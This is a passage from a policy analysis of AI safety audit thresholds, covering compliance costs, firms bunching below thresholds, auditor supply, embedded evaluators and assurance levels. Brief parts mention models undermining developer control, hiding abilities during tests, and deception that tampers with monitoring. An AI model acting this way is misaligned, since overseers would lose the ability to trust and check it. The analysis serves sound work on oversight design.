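| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Developer 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In general, a minimum safety rule for the specialist alone backfires if the minimum is lower than the safety the firms would have reached anyway and the developer earns more by doing the least that keeps the specialist in business. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with squared costs, some such minimum exists for every split that gives both firms a share. They found the same effect in simulations where the firms also invest in performance.

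The last row is the paper's example of a rule that works. Both firms earn more than they would with no rule, because each can count on the other to do its part. A minimum of 1 for the specialist alone would also produce a final safety of 1. But with an equal split, the developer would do only enough to let the specialist break even, and a small firm that makes no profit might not last long.

This is a warning for people who, like a16z, would regulate the use of AI but not its development. It also gives large developers a motive to favour rules that bind only their customers, since the developer in the second row earns about 30% more than it would without regulation. The comparison with a16z's position isn't exact, because punishing harmful uses afterwards is different from setting a minimum standard in advance.

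The result depends on the strong assumptions that buyers will pay more for a safer product, that each firm can predict how the other will respond, and that penalties are strict enough to make the specialist always comply. New York City's experience with hiring audits makes the last assumption doubtful. The result also assumes that the developer is willing to cut safety because one customer has a new legal duty. A laboratory that sells a single model to thousands of firms in different fields has less reason to do so. However, in the paper's example with three specialists, a rule for specialists alone still lowered safety in two of the three fields.

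The assumption that the specialist can only add to the safety it receives is the one that fits the fine-tuning experiments worst. Qi and colleagues' models became less safe after harmless training, and a specialist that doesn't test its version may not know how much safety it has removed. A rule that covers only the developer does well in the table partly because the formulas rule out such losses. If they allowed them, the 0.75 in the third row could be much lower, and nobody would know without testing the specialist's product.

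## What thresholds cost and how firms respond to them

A law that exempts smaller developers spares them the cost of an audit, but a developer faces the full cost as soon as it outgrows the exemption. Some firms may find it cheaper to stay small, or to appear small, than to hire an auditor. Their incentive to do so depends on what the audit costs and what they would earn by growing.

### The jump in cost

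Much of the work in an audit is the same for a small firm as for a large one. The auditor has to arrange secure access, learn how the developer trains and tests its models, and write a report. A $1 million audit would cost 10% of annual revenue for a firm with $10 million of revenue, and 0.2% for a firm with $500 million.

Suppose the audit costs F dollars a year and the firm keeps a share m of each extra dollar of revenue as profit. Growing past the threshold pays only if

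extra revenue > F / m

If an audit costs $3 million and a firm's margin is 20%, a firm at Illinois's $500 million threshold needs $15 million of extra revenue, or 3% more, to break even on the audit. A firm that expects to reach only $510 million would make more money by staying just below the threshold. With a $10 million threshold, a $1 million audit and the same margin, a firm would need $5 million of extra revenue, or 50% more. A low threshold can therefore discourage growth over a much wider range of sizes, in proportion to the threshold, even when the audit is cheaper.

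The faster a firm grows, the less time it spends in that range. A firm whose revenue doubles every year goes from $500 million to $515 million in about two weeks and from $10 million to $15 million in seven months. At 5% growth a year, the same steps take seven months and more than eight years. A fast-growing AI developer would be unlikely to turn customers away to delay a $3 million bill by a few weeks.

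The formula leaves out several factors. F should include more than the auditor's fee, because Illinois also requires a safety framework above the same threshold, and staff have to spend time with the auditor. Some of these costs rise with the size of the firm. An audit may also attract customers, which would lower its net cost. Many AI developers have no profit margin to put into the formula, since they spend more than they earn in the hope of profits later. For them, a year of deliberately slow growth could scare off investors and cost far more than F.

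### Why high costs don't settle who should be exempt

Kaplow (2019), in *Optimal regulation with exemptions*, uses an economic model to show that exempting small firms changes how much firms produce and which firms produce it. The usual argument for exemptions, that complying would cost small firms more than it is worth to everyone else, is incomplete because it leaves out these effects.

In the model, which Kaplow first set out in a 2017 working paper, firms differ in how cheaply they can produce. The regulator can see how much a firm produces but not how cheaply. Each unit of output does some harm to outsiders. Complying reduces that harm without eliminating it, and costs the firm a fixed sum plus an amount per unit. Only firms that produce more than a set quantity have to comply.

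The most efficient firms grow past the threshold quantity and comply. Firms of middling efficiency stop exactly at it, though many could profitably sell more. This crowding below a threshold is called bunching. The least efficient firms would be below the threshold anyway, but some of them would have to close if they had to comply.

Exempt firms can cause a disproportionate share of the harm, because each unit they produce is more harmful and the exemption moves production towards them. Kaplow cites evidence that small Chinese manufacturers, which faced laxer regulation, contributed heavily to water pollution, and that American production shifted to small new plants that inspectors rarely visited. Small firms also have less to fear from lawsuits, because they can't pay large damages. A ten-person AI laboratory couldn't compensate the victims of a catastrophe, so the threat of a lawsuit gives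 it less reason to be careful than it gives Google.

Higher compliance costs don't imply that the law should exempt more firms. Consider a firm that is exactly undecided between complying and shrinking to the exempt size. If legislators raise the threshold slightly, the firm shrinks. It saves the cost of complying but loses the profit on the output it gives up. Because the firm was undecided, these amounts are equal, so only the harm to outsiders is left to compare.

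Suppose this firm would sell 130 units if it complied and 100 if it were exempt. If a regulated unit does $1 of harm and an unregulated unit does $2, the total harm rises from $130 to $200 when the firm shrinks. If the regulation is nearly useless and a regulated unit still does $1.80 of harm, the total falls from $234 to $200, and society is better off when the firm avoids the rule. The cost of compliance appears in neither comparison. (Raising the threshold also lets the firms already bunched there produce more, which adds to both their profits and the harm they do.)

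Higher compliance costs still matter indirectly, because they change which firm is undecided between complying and shrinking to qualify for the exemption. That firm will be more efficient and have further to shrink, which favours a higher threshold. But several other effects could raise or lower the best threshold, so the overall direction is uncertain. Kaplow also shows that if unregulated output is harmful enough, the best policy may be to exempt nobody, however expensive compliance is. Some firms will then close, but they would have done more harm than good.

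To justify exempting an AI laboratory, someone must therefore show both that an audit is expensive and that the laboratory would do little harm without one.

Kaplow's model fits AI imperfectly because it assumes that harm rises with output, whereas a laboratory can train a dangerous system before it sells anything. A developer that holds down its revenue to avoid an audit may be just as dangerous as before, so the benefit Kaplow sees in shrinking could disappear, which strengthens the case against exemptions. But Kaplow deliberately leaves out competition and new firms' difficulty in raising money, the main concerns of people who want to protect start-ups.

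### American companies near $75 million

Researchers have studied the audit threshold in Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in detail. Congress passed the Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires managers of public companies to assess their own controls over financial reporting, and an outside auditor to attest to that assessment. The auditor's part resembles a compliance audit of an AI developer, since both test whether a firm's internal procedures work.

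Since 2004, the attestation rule has applied to companies whose public float (the value of shares held by outside investors) is at least $75 million. Regulators repeatedly postponed it for smaller companies, and Congress exempted them permanently in 2010.

Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used the delay as a natural experiment, comparing companies that had to comply with similar ones that did not. Companies that complied reported their earnings more conservatively, which is arguably a benefit, but on balance the law reduced the market value of small firms. Iliev estimated that audit fees rose by 86%, according to *SOX after Ten Years*, a review of research on the Act.

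Two later studies measured the same cost. McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues compared companies with floats between $25 million and $125 million, and describe their work on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The US Government Accountability Office followed 98 companies as they lost their exemption (*Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, 2025).

| Study | Period | Effect on audit fees |
|---|---|---|
| Iliev | 2004 | 86% higher, or about $528,000 for the average firm studied |
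| McCallen and colleagues | 2004 to 2015 | 50% higher |
| GAO | 2019 to 2023 | Median rise of 13%, or $219,000, in the year of the change |

Timing explains some of the difference. In 2004 auditors and companies were still learning how to apply the rule, and many companies had to repair controls that should already have been working. GAO's figure also leaves out some of the cost, because companies often start paying for extra checks before they lose the exemption. Their fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 in the previous year. GAO warns that its sample does not represent all public companies.

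The cost may not fall as everyone gains experience. *SOX after Ten Years* reports that surveys of companies of all sizes found large declines. McCallen and colleagues found that the extra cost near the threshold shrank in 2009 and 2010 but then returned to about its early level, after regulators began pressing auditors to test controls more thoroughly. Costs in AI could likewise fall and then rise again if a serious incident made regulators stricter.

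Compliance takes a larger share of revenue at smaller firms. GAO cites a 2023 survey in which companies with more than $10 billion of revenue spent about $1.8 million on internal compliance, while those with $1 billion to $10 billion spent $1 million to $1.3 million. Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms* reported an earlier GAO study, which found that the smallest public companies paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, against 13 cents for companies worth over $1 billion. Regulators had not yet applied the attestation rule to the smallest companies, so they were already paying proportionally more for ordinary audits.

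But the cost is not entirely fixed. Accounting Today's *Audit fee increases don’t lead to better audit quality, says study* reports average fee increases of 107.8% for small companies covered by the rule and 86.4% for large ones. A flat cost would have raised large companies' fees by only a tiny percentage. So the F/m formula may understate what an audit costs a large developer with many models and teams.

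### How companies stayed below the line

*Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) found that some exempt companies tried to stay small. It compared exempt companies with slightly larger ones that already had to comply, before and after the Act. The larger companies were a useful comparison because they had little to gain from shrinking slightly. To escape the rule, they would generally have had to get both their float and their revenue below $25 million for two years.

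In a 2008 draft of the paper, Gao and colleagues estimated that the Act raised exempt companies' chance of being below $75 million a year later by 8.5 percentage points, relative to the larger companies. This is a moderate effect, since about 77% of all companies in the sample were below the threshold anyway. Most exempt companies were far below it and had no reason to react.

The exempt companies closest to the threshold, those with floats of $45 million or more, reduced their investment by 3.3% of their total assets compared with smaller exempt companies. They were also more likely to pay cash out to shareholders, which lowers the value of the company. Critics of thresholds worry about this lost investment because the public loses whatever it would have produced.

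The 3.3% figure is less certain than the evidence that companies stayed below the threshold. *SOX after Ten Years* describes a later study that found investment fell on both sides of the threshold, and that the decline began before the Act. Gao and colleagues adjusted for the earlier period, but companies near the threshold might still have been following a different trend for other reasons.

Companies also found ways to look smaller on the one day each year that determined their status. In a sample of 175 company-quarters, Gao and colleagues found that the share of bad news in exempt companies' announcements rose by about 29 percentage points in the quarter before that day, relative to the comparison group. Exempt companies were also somewhat less likely to report higher earnings in that quarter. *A study of firms surrounding the threshold of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Compliance* likewise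 found that market values fell temporarily around the day they were measured, and that companies with powerful chief executives did more to avoid the threshold. Because the threshold counts only shares, a company could also borrow instead of issuing stock. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (2016) examines that choice.

Researchers can use bunching to estimate what a rule costs, because a company's willingness to give up growth shows how much it wants to avoid the duties above a threshold. Using this approach, *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) estimated that disclosure and governance rules together cost the median American public company 4.1% of its market value. For companies near the thresholds, each of the three rules studied cost between 1.2% and 1.8%, according to Columbia Business School. These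 costs explained only a small part of the fall in the number of public companies. The method measures only the cost to the company, so it can't show whether investors gained more than the company lost.

### Did exempt companies do more harm?

Kaplow's argument also depends on how much harm exempt firms do. In accounting, one rough measure is how often companies correct, or "restate", their published accounts. GAO cites a report which found that exempt companies accounted for 62% of restatements in 2023, though they make up about half of all companies. In GAO's own sample of 100 restatements, 73% of the exempt companies admitted to both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 59% of the others.

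The missing audit may not be to blame for these figures, because exempt companies are smaller and often younger, and might make more mistakes even if an auditor checked their controls. Official data for 2014 to 2016 suggest that age may be the reason. Small exempt companies restated their accounts about as often as mid-sized covered ones (2.5% and 2.7% a year), while recently listed companies with a separate exemption did so more often, at 4%.

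McCallen and colleagues come closer to isolating the audit's effect, because they compare companies of similar size. They found no evidence that the attestation rule made accounts more reliable near the threshold, which is a strong reason to doubt that an expensive audit must be a useful one. In Kaplow's terms, regulated output may have been about as harmful as unregulated output, in which case pushing companies above the threshold achieves little. But the finding applies only to companies near $75 million, and an audit may well do more good at larger, more complicated companies.

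Auditors also miss problems. GAO describes a study of companies that later restated their accounts. Only 34% of them had received an adverse opinion on their controls during the period of the errors or the year before. AI auditors will have less experience and less settled standards, so they are unlikely to do better at first.

### French firms with 49 employees

Many French labour rules take effect when a firm reaches 50 employees, whatever its industry. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen estimated the effects of this threshold using data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. Microeconomic Insights' *Why small isn't always beautiful* charts firm sizes and shows an unusually large number of French firms just below 50 employees and fewer than expected at every size above. The chart for American firms shows no such break.

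In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), the published version of the work, Garicano and colleagues estimate that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the loss to the whole economy at 3.4% of GDP, mainly because French wages did not fall enough to offset the cost. With perfectly flexible wages, the loss would have been 1.3%. Workers lost most, while small firms gained because the rules held back their larger competitors.

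An AI audit threshold would not do damage on that scale, since it would affect perhaps a dozen firms rather than every employer in a country. The French rules also act like a tax on each worker, so a firm with 500 employees still has a reason to hire fewer people, whereas the cost of an audit is closer to a lump sum. Once a developer has passed the threshold and paid for the audit, it has much less reason to restrain its growth. An AI threshold should therefore distort the size of firms close to it, but not that of all the firms above it.

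### What an AI audit might cost

Brundage and colleagues estimate the price of AI audits at four "AI Assurance Levels", which range from an engagement of a few weeks to continuous access with specialised technical checks. Their figures are rough, with "very high uncertainty". The table applies the F/m formula to these estimates, assuming a 20% margin and one engagement a year. It uses $3 million for the two highest levels, which they price at "several million dollars annually".

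| Level of audit | Estimated cost | Extra revenue needed to break even | Share of $500 million | Share of $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1.5 million to $3 million | 0.3% to 0.6% | 15% to 30% |
| 2: several months | $1 million or more | $5 million or more | 1% or more | 50% or more |
| 3 and 4: continuous access | $3 million | $15 million | 3% | 150% |

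Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced systems. Neither level should cost enough to change how fast a firm with $500 million in revenue chooses to grow, but even the cheapest audit could affect that choice for a firm with $10 million.

Revenue, however, is a poor guide to whether a firm can afford an audit. A firm just above the FRONTIER Act's revenue threshold for audits takes in only about $17 million a year. But to be covered, it must also meet the Act's spending test, so a $1 million yearly audit would add at most about 0.3% to what it spends on AI development.

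Biotechnology firms are a similar case, because they spend years developing a product before they sell anything. Mainly to help them, American accounting rules have since 2020 exempted companies with less than $100 million of revenue, even if their floats exceed $75 million. The exemption ends once the float reaches $700 million. A comparable limit in an AI law would cover a laboratory that investors value at billions of dollars, even if it had no sales.

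The table's figures cover only the audit, and a developer's own work could cost as much. One biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would add $500,000 to its audit fees and $400,000 to its internal costs. McCallen and colleagues estimated that overheads, which include most internal compliance work, were 25% higher at companies that had to comply. If AI developers faced a similar increase, the auditor's fee would be the smaller part of the total cost.

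ACT cites European Commission estimates of hundreds of thousands of euros for one high-risk product. These estimates cover the general cost of complying with the AI Act, not the price of an outside audit, so they can't simply be added to the figures from Brundage and colleagues.

AI audits may get cheaper as auditors automate the work and spread the initial cost of secure facilities over several years. Brundage and colleagues expect both, but they point out that spending more on computing power for audits may be worthwhile as the danger of missing something grows. That could cancel out the savings.

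### How AI developers could stay below a threshold

The cheapest way for a developer to avoid an audit is to change when it makes sales or how it assigns costs, neither of which would make its models safer. A developer with $520 million of revenue might delay some December sales until January, because Illinois counts revenue from the previous calendar year. The companies that announced bad news before their measurement day did something similar. Delaying sales would work less well under the FRONTIER Act, which adds up revenue over 36 months, but a developer close to the Act's spending threshold could assign more of a shared data centre's cost to serving customers, which the bill does not count.

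Splitting a company in two would have the same drawback. One company could train the models and another sell them, so that neither met every test for coverage. The American laws count affiliates to prevent this, so the owners would have to make the companies genuinely independent, and few founders would give up control of a valuable business to save $1 million a year. The FRONTIER Act's faulty definition of an affiliate makes splitting easier, because a corporate group might only have to arrange for the parent to own the laboratory directly. If Congress leaves the definition as it is, splitting seems the most likely form of avoidance.

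Limiting training compute would be a real sacrifice for only some developers. A company that planned to use 1.1×10^26 operations could stop just below 10^26, save some money and probably lose very little capability, but one that planned to use 10^27 would have to give up nine-tenths of its training run. Suppose each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour. A run of 10^26 operations would then take about 28 million chip-hours and cost roughly $83 million. A company willing to spend ten times that to lead the field would not give up the attempt to avoid a $3 million audit.

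So developers that are catching up are the most likely to bunch below the compute threshold, and they have the most to gain from it. A developer that has already trained a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer under California's definition, so it would gain nothing by keeping its next model below that level. The accounting companies that already had to comply were in much the same position.

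Kaplow's comparison gives a way to judge whether this kind of avoidance does harm. If a developer trained a much weaker model to escape the audit, the public might be safer than if it had trained the stronger one and hired an auditor. If it cut its training compute by only a tenth, the danger would be about the same and there would be no audit. The small cut seems more likely, since a developer would want to give up as little as possible. It could also make up for the lost compute with better data.

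A large company could instead pay a small one to take the risk. Suppose a firm with $20 billion of revenue invests in an independent laboratory with $100 million of revenue, and the laboratory trains a frontier model that the investor then sells. Illinois would not require an audit of the laboratory, because its revenue is too low, or of the investor, if the investor has never trained a frontier model and does not control the laboratory. This is the shift of activity towards exempt firms that Kaplow describes. The FRONTIER Act would do better, because it would require the laboratory to have an auditor once it had spent $1 billion on AI development over the three-year period.

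Releasing a finished model through a small company would achieve less. The large developer that trained the model would still need its own audit, because the American laws put that duty on whoever did the training. The small company might escape the duties that apply at release, but an auditor could still examine how the large developer tested the model and why it handed the model over.

Developers could also leave a market. After Sarbanes-Oxley, 370 American companies withdrew their shares from public reporting between 2002 and 2004, compared with 114 between 1998 and 2001, according to *SOX after Ten Years*. They tended to be small and struggling, with weaker accounts than the companies that stayed. Some foreign companies, also smaller and less profitable, listed in London instead of New York. Other changes in those years probably contributed, since many of the companies that left the market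 were too small to need the attestation.

The leading AI developers would lose far more by leaving the United States or the EU than they would pay an auditor. A small foreign laboratory with few American customers might well leave. If it published its model's weights, Americans could still download them, but the regulator would no longer have influence over the laboratory.

American law has not yet required any developer to hire a safety auditor, so it would be hard to observe firms avoiding that duty. OpenAI may have trained GPT-5 with less compute than the American threshold, but the industry's shift towards later stages of training explains that at least as well as a wish to avoid regulation. Even after Illinois's first audits fall due, outsiders may struggle to tell firms that avoided the law from firms it never covered, as researchers did with New York City's hiring audits.

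Bunching will also be harder to detect in AI than it was in accounting. Ewens and colleagues could compare the sizes of public companies before and after a rule took effect, but only a dozen or so developers may be near an AI threshold, and the largest seldom publish how much compute they use. A regulator could learn more by requiring a short, confidential compute report from anyone who trains a model with more than, say, 3×10^25 operations. If several developers then reported runs of 9.9×10^25, the regulator could investigate whether they were deliberately staying below a 10^26 threshold.

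## Whether there are enough auditors, and how duties can be scaled to size

If a legislature extended audits to a hundred more developers, there would have to be enough auditors to do the work. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent assessment of frontier AI safety. More than 100 of them were technical staff at UK AISI, which works for the British government and does not sell audits. The nonprofit METR had between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo Research, which specialises in deceptive behaviour, had 15 to 20. These numbers have probably grown since. Conventional security auditors, who test whether an intruder could break into a company's network, are much easier to hire, but few of them know how to protect a model's weights or test its behaviour.

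### Auditors inside the laboratories

Some of these specialists now work inside the companies they assess. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and internal access broadly like that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask for narrow redactions, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

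METR is the only evaluator with this much access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture's involvement may matter more for the supply of auditors than the six METR places, because a large consultancy can recruit and train many more staff than a small nonprofit can.

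A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their developer's control (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce, another nonprofit, will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*), so it is closer to an internal audit than to a safety audit.

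OpenAI's assessors have less freedom than METR has at Anthropic. A researcher told Boise State Public Radio that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, and that none of the four organisations can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of the "employee-level access" that Sam Altman promised in September. More auditors would not fix this, but a law could by giving auditors a right to the records and staff they need, as the FRONTIER Act would.

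### How many people wider coverage would need

METR and Apollo have each embedded a team of six, which is a large share of their staff. Going by the January staff figures, METR has placed 12% to 29% of its people at Anthropic alone, and Apollo 30% to 40% at OpenAI. A security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* thinks six people are still far too few to audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time just keeping up with its documents.

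The table gives a rough idea of how many auditors different rules would need, assuming that an auditor costs $300,000 a year including overheads. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, the fee for their lowest level of audit would pay for one or two auditors for a year, and the fee for their second level would pay for a little over three.

| Who is audited | Kind of audit | Auditors needed, full-time |
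|---|---|---|
| The 5 largest developers | Six embedded auditors each, all year | 30 |
| 12 large developers | Second-level audit every year | About 40 |
| 100 smaller developers | Lowest-level audit every year | 100 to 200 |
| 18,000 firms that use or modify models | Two weeks of one auditor's time each | About 750 |

There are enough specialists today to staff the first two rows, even if the embedded teams doubled in size. The third row would require most of the specialists who don't already work for governments. There won't be enough for the last row, which uses the number of customers Microsoft's OpenAI service had at the end of 2023, for years. Brundage and colleagues use different reasoning but reach a similar conclusion. They think auditors could probably cover all frontier developers at the lower levels by recruiting from universities and large professional firms, but couldn't do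 so at the highest level any time soon.

Auditing too few firms can also make auditors financially dependent on their clients. In other industries, an auditor's independence is in doubt if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its annual fees. An AI auditor with five equal clients would get 20% from each, and would need at least seven to get below 15%. If the law covers only five developers, any auditor with no other clients will exceed the usual limit. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit, though auditors could also take on work outside frontier AI.

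The same few organisations also assess most of the leading developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. A single assessor can compare companies using the same methods, but any gap in those methods will affect all of its assessments.

### Laws that try to create auditors

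California, Virginia and Illinois all passed laws on AI auditing in 2026, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. Illinois created demand for auditors by requiring audits, and the other two states have begun to address the supply.

Under California's SB 813, the Government Operations Agency convenes working groups to set standards and procedures for independent verification organizations. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Neither bill requires developers to hire an auditor. A register should help buyers avoid frauds, but it could also reduce the number of auditors at first if the state makes joining so hard that small research groups decide it isn't worth the trouble.

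Virginia's HB 797 directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to conduct a study and recommend legislation for licensing auditors. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027, though it is not a neutral source, having advised on or testified about several of these measures. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment, also concludes that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

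The FRONTIER Act would create a national licence for IVOs. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days from enactment to write the rules. Under the U.S. House text, an applicant would have to submit a plan covering its tests, its staff's qualifications, any subcontractors, and how it will keep its methods up to date. Expert panels could advise on whether to grant or revoke a licence.

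An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. This gives IVOs a strong reason to look for problems. Losing the licence would be nearly the only penalty they faced, because the bill protects them from lawsuits over catastrophes except in cases of wilful misconduct. Brundage and colleagues explain that legislators might offer such protection because auditors are small compared with the damage a frontier model could do, and might otherwise refuse to examine the most dangerous models. But they warn against leaving a gap in which neither the auditor nor the developer is liable.

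The bill adapts its duties to the supply of IVOs only for the largest developers. They would have a year to retain an IVO, starting when the Under Secretary first licensed one with room for a client. If no organisation qualified, the year would never start. The yearly compliance audit would begin a year after enactment, regardless of the supply of auditors. The auditor would not need a licence, only demonstrated competence that includes experience with frontier safety specialists. Accounting firms could therefore enter this market by hiring some of the few hundred people that the IVOs also need.

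Each year the GAO would report to Congress on how many IVOs held licences, how independent they were, whether they could meet demand and what kept others out. Congress has never had such figures, and they would be a much better basis for widening coverage than guesswork. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the IVO model, hopes that competition between licensed verifiers will improve their methods faster than fixed rules could. Competition could equally reward lenient verifiers, unless the threat of losing a licence deters them.

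### Four levels of assurance

Audits can also vary in depth. The table compares the four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose. Higher levels support more confidence in the auditor's conclusions.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the audit can find | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks or months; queries to several versions of one system; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed models |
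| 2, moderate | At least several months; partial access to models' internals; safety records, samples of logs and interviews across the company | Carelessness; selective reporting of test results | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models, staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Deception that tampers with the monitoring itself |
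| 4, very high | Continuous access; tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, even over small training runs | Entirely new ways to cheat |

At the first level, the auditor mostly takes the company's word. At the second, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers use. The fourth level is meant for situations such as an agreement between the United States and China, in which each side expects the other to cheat.

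In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought auditors could already carry out first-level audits and might manage the second level by mid-2026. They thought the third might be possible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if heavy investment began soon. METR's position at Anthropic seems to give it most of the access that the second level requires. OpenAI's arrangements are narrower because each organisation examines one part of the company's work.

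Brundage and colleagues suggest that a law could require different levels above different thresholds, perhaps the ones transparency laws already use. They don't say exactly where each level should begin, but they recommend the second level for the most advanced companies, which they tentatively define as those that, in the past year, have produced a system within three months of the state of the art. Under the FRONTIER Act, the simplest match would be the first level for large developers and the second for very large ones.

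The bill also scales duties by adding an adequacy assessment for its top tier. The depth of an audit is a separate choice from whether it assesses adequacy, since an auditor could spend a year checking compliance with a weak framework, or three weeks forming a view on whether a framework is adequate. A legislator who wants to spare small firms should decide both, and may also want to limit the audit's scope. For example, a ten-person laboratory whose model can break into corporate networks might need a second-level audit of how it guards the weights and who can use the model, but no review of its compute records or board minutes.

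### A phased audit and a platform audit

California already has a rule that brings businesses into an audit duty by size. Its privacy regulations, which the state completed in 2025, require yearly cybersecurity audits of businesses whose handling of personal data poses a significant risk, for example because they have over about $26 million in revenue and process the data of at least 250,000 consumers. The first reports are due on different dates:

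- April 2028 for businesses with more than $100 million in revenue
- April 2029 for those with $50 million to $100 million
- April 2030 for those with less than $50 million

The rule requires the same audit of every business it covers but gives smaller ones more time. This also gives auditors advance notice of how much work is coming, and large firms effectively pay for auditors to learn the job before small firms need them. A business can use its own employees as auditors if they are sufficiently independent, so many of these audits would not count as safety audits in the sense used here. No reports are due until 2028, so it is too early to tell whether phasing works.

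A schedule like this would suit AI if danger rose with revenue, but it would work badly for the laboratory with $3 billion of AI spending and no sales, which would be audited last. Legislators could phase audits in by AI spending, or by the capability of a developer's best model, and keep the rest of the design.

The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, requires independent yearly audits only of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The platform pays the auditor, but the auditor can't have sold it related consulting in the year before, can't make the fee depend on the result, and can't audit the same platform for more than ten years running. The threshold doesn't depend on revenue, so Wikipedia, a nonprofit site, needs an audit just as Facebook does.

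The European Commission named the first 19 services in April 2023, and most of their first audit reports appeared in late 2024. Large accounting firms did most of the work. This is encouraging evidence that auditors appear when a law guarantees them clients, even for a subject nobody had audited on this scale. But those firms could reassign thousands of existing staff, and checking a platform's complaints process is closer to their usual business than determining whether a model is hiding an ability during tests. AI audits under a similar law might arrive just as quickly but be much less thorough.

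Neither precedent supports full audits of thousands of small AI firms. California's rule is the closer of the two, and it allows self-examination.

### Lighter checks for smaller developers

Small developers could share one set of tests. A public body would maintain the simulated networks and question sets, and each developer would submit its model instead of building its own tests or hiring a specialist. If 100 developers each took the ten-attempt hacking test, at the earlier estimate of up to $5,000 in usage per developer, the total would be up to $500,000. That is within the price range of one first-level audit, though the public body would also have to pay for staff and equipment.

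A shared test is weaker because developers can train for it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies promise not to keep an auditor's questions or train on them. They also recommend that auditors plant identifiable text in the test material, so that they can later check whether a model has learned from it. A regulator could also hold back some tests and change them every year.

Random audits would deal with firms that don't do what they promise. If an agency audited 15 of 300 small developers each year, it would need perhaps 15 to 30 auditors at the first level, and each developer would face a 5% chance of an audit. A firm that saved $100,000 a year by skipping its safety tests would be tempted to take that chance unless the penalty was above $2 million, which a small firm might be unable to pay. The threat of losing the right to release a model would probably work better. Unlike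 every other method, random selection also finds problems that nobody suspected. But 15 audits is a small sample, so even if none of them found anything, more than 15% of the 300 developers could still be breaking the rules.

An agency could instead wait for an incident before ordering an audit. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, including after a critical safety incident or a major change to a model, but only for very large developers. Extending this power to cover every frontier developer would require almost no additional auditors, since most of them would never have such an incident.

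Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face breach. They began with two days on site and eventually had six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". So three people can investigate a serious incident within days, but AI agents can't yet replace a much larger team. Better agents would ease the shortage of auditors more than any licensing law, although there is an obvious problem with relying on a developer's own model to investigate that developer.

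For dangers too serious to wait for, a capability test would be a better trigger for an audit. Suppose all 100 small developers took the shared hacking test and models from five of them completed the attack. The regulator would then need auditors for five firms instead of 100. First-level audits of those five would take five to ten people, and second-level audits fewer than 20. With a screen like this, the shortage of auditors is no longer a good reason to ignore small developers, though the lack of an accepted screen for biology remains a much stronger reason.

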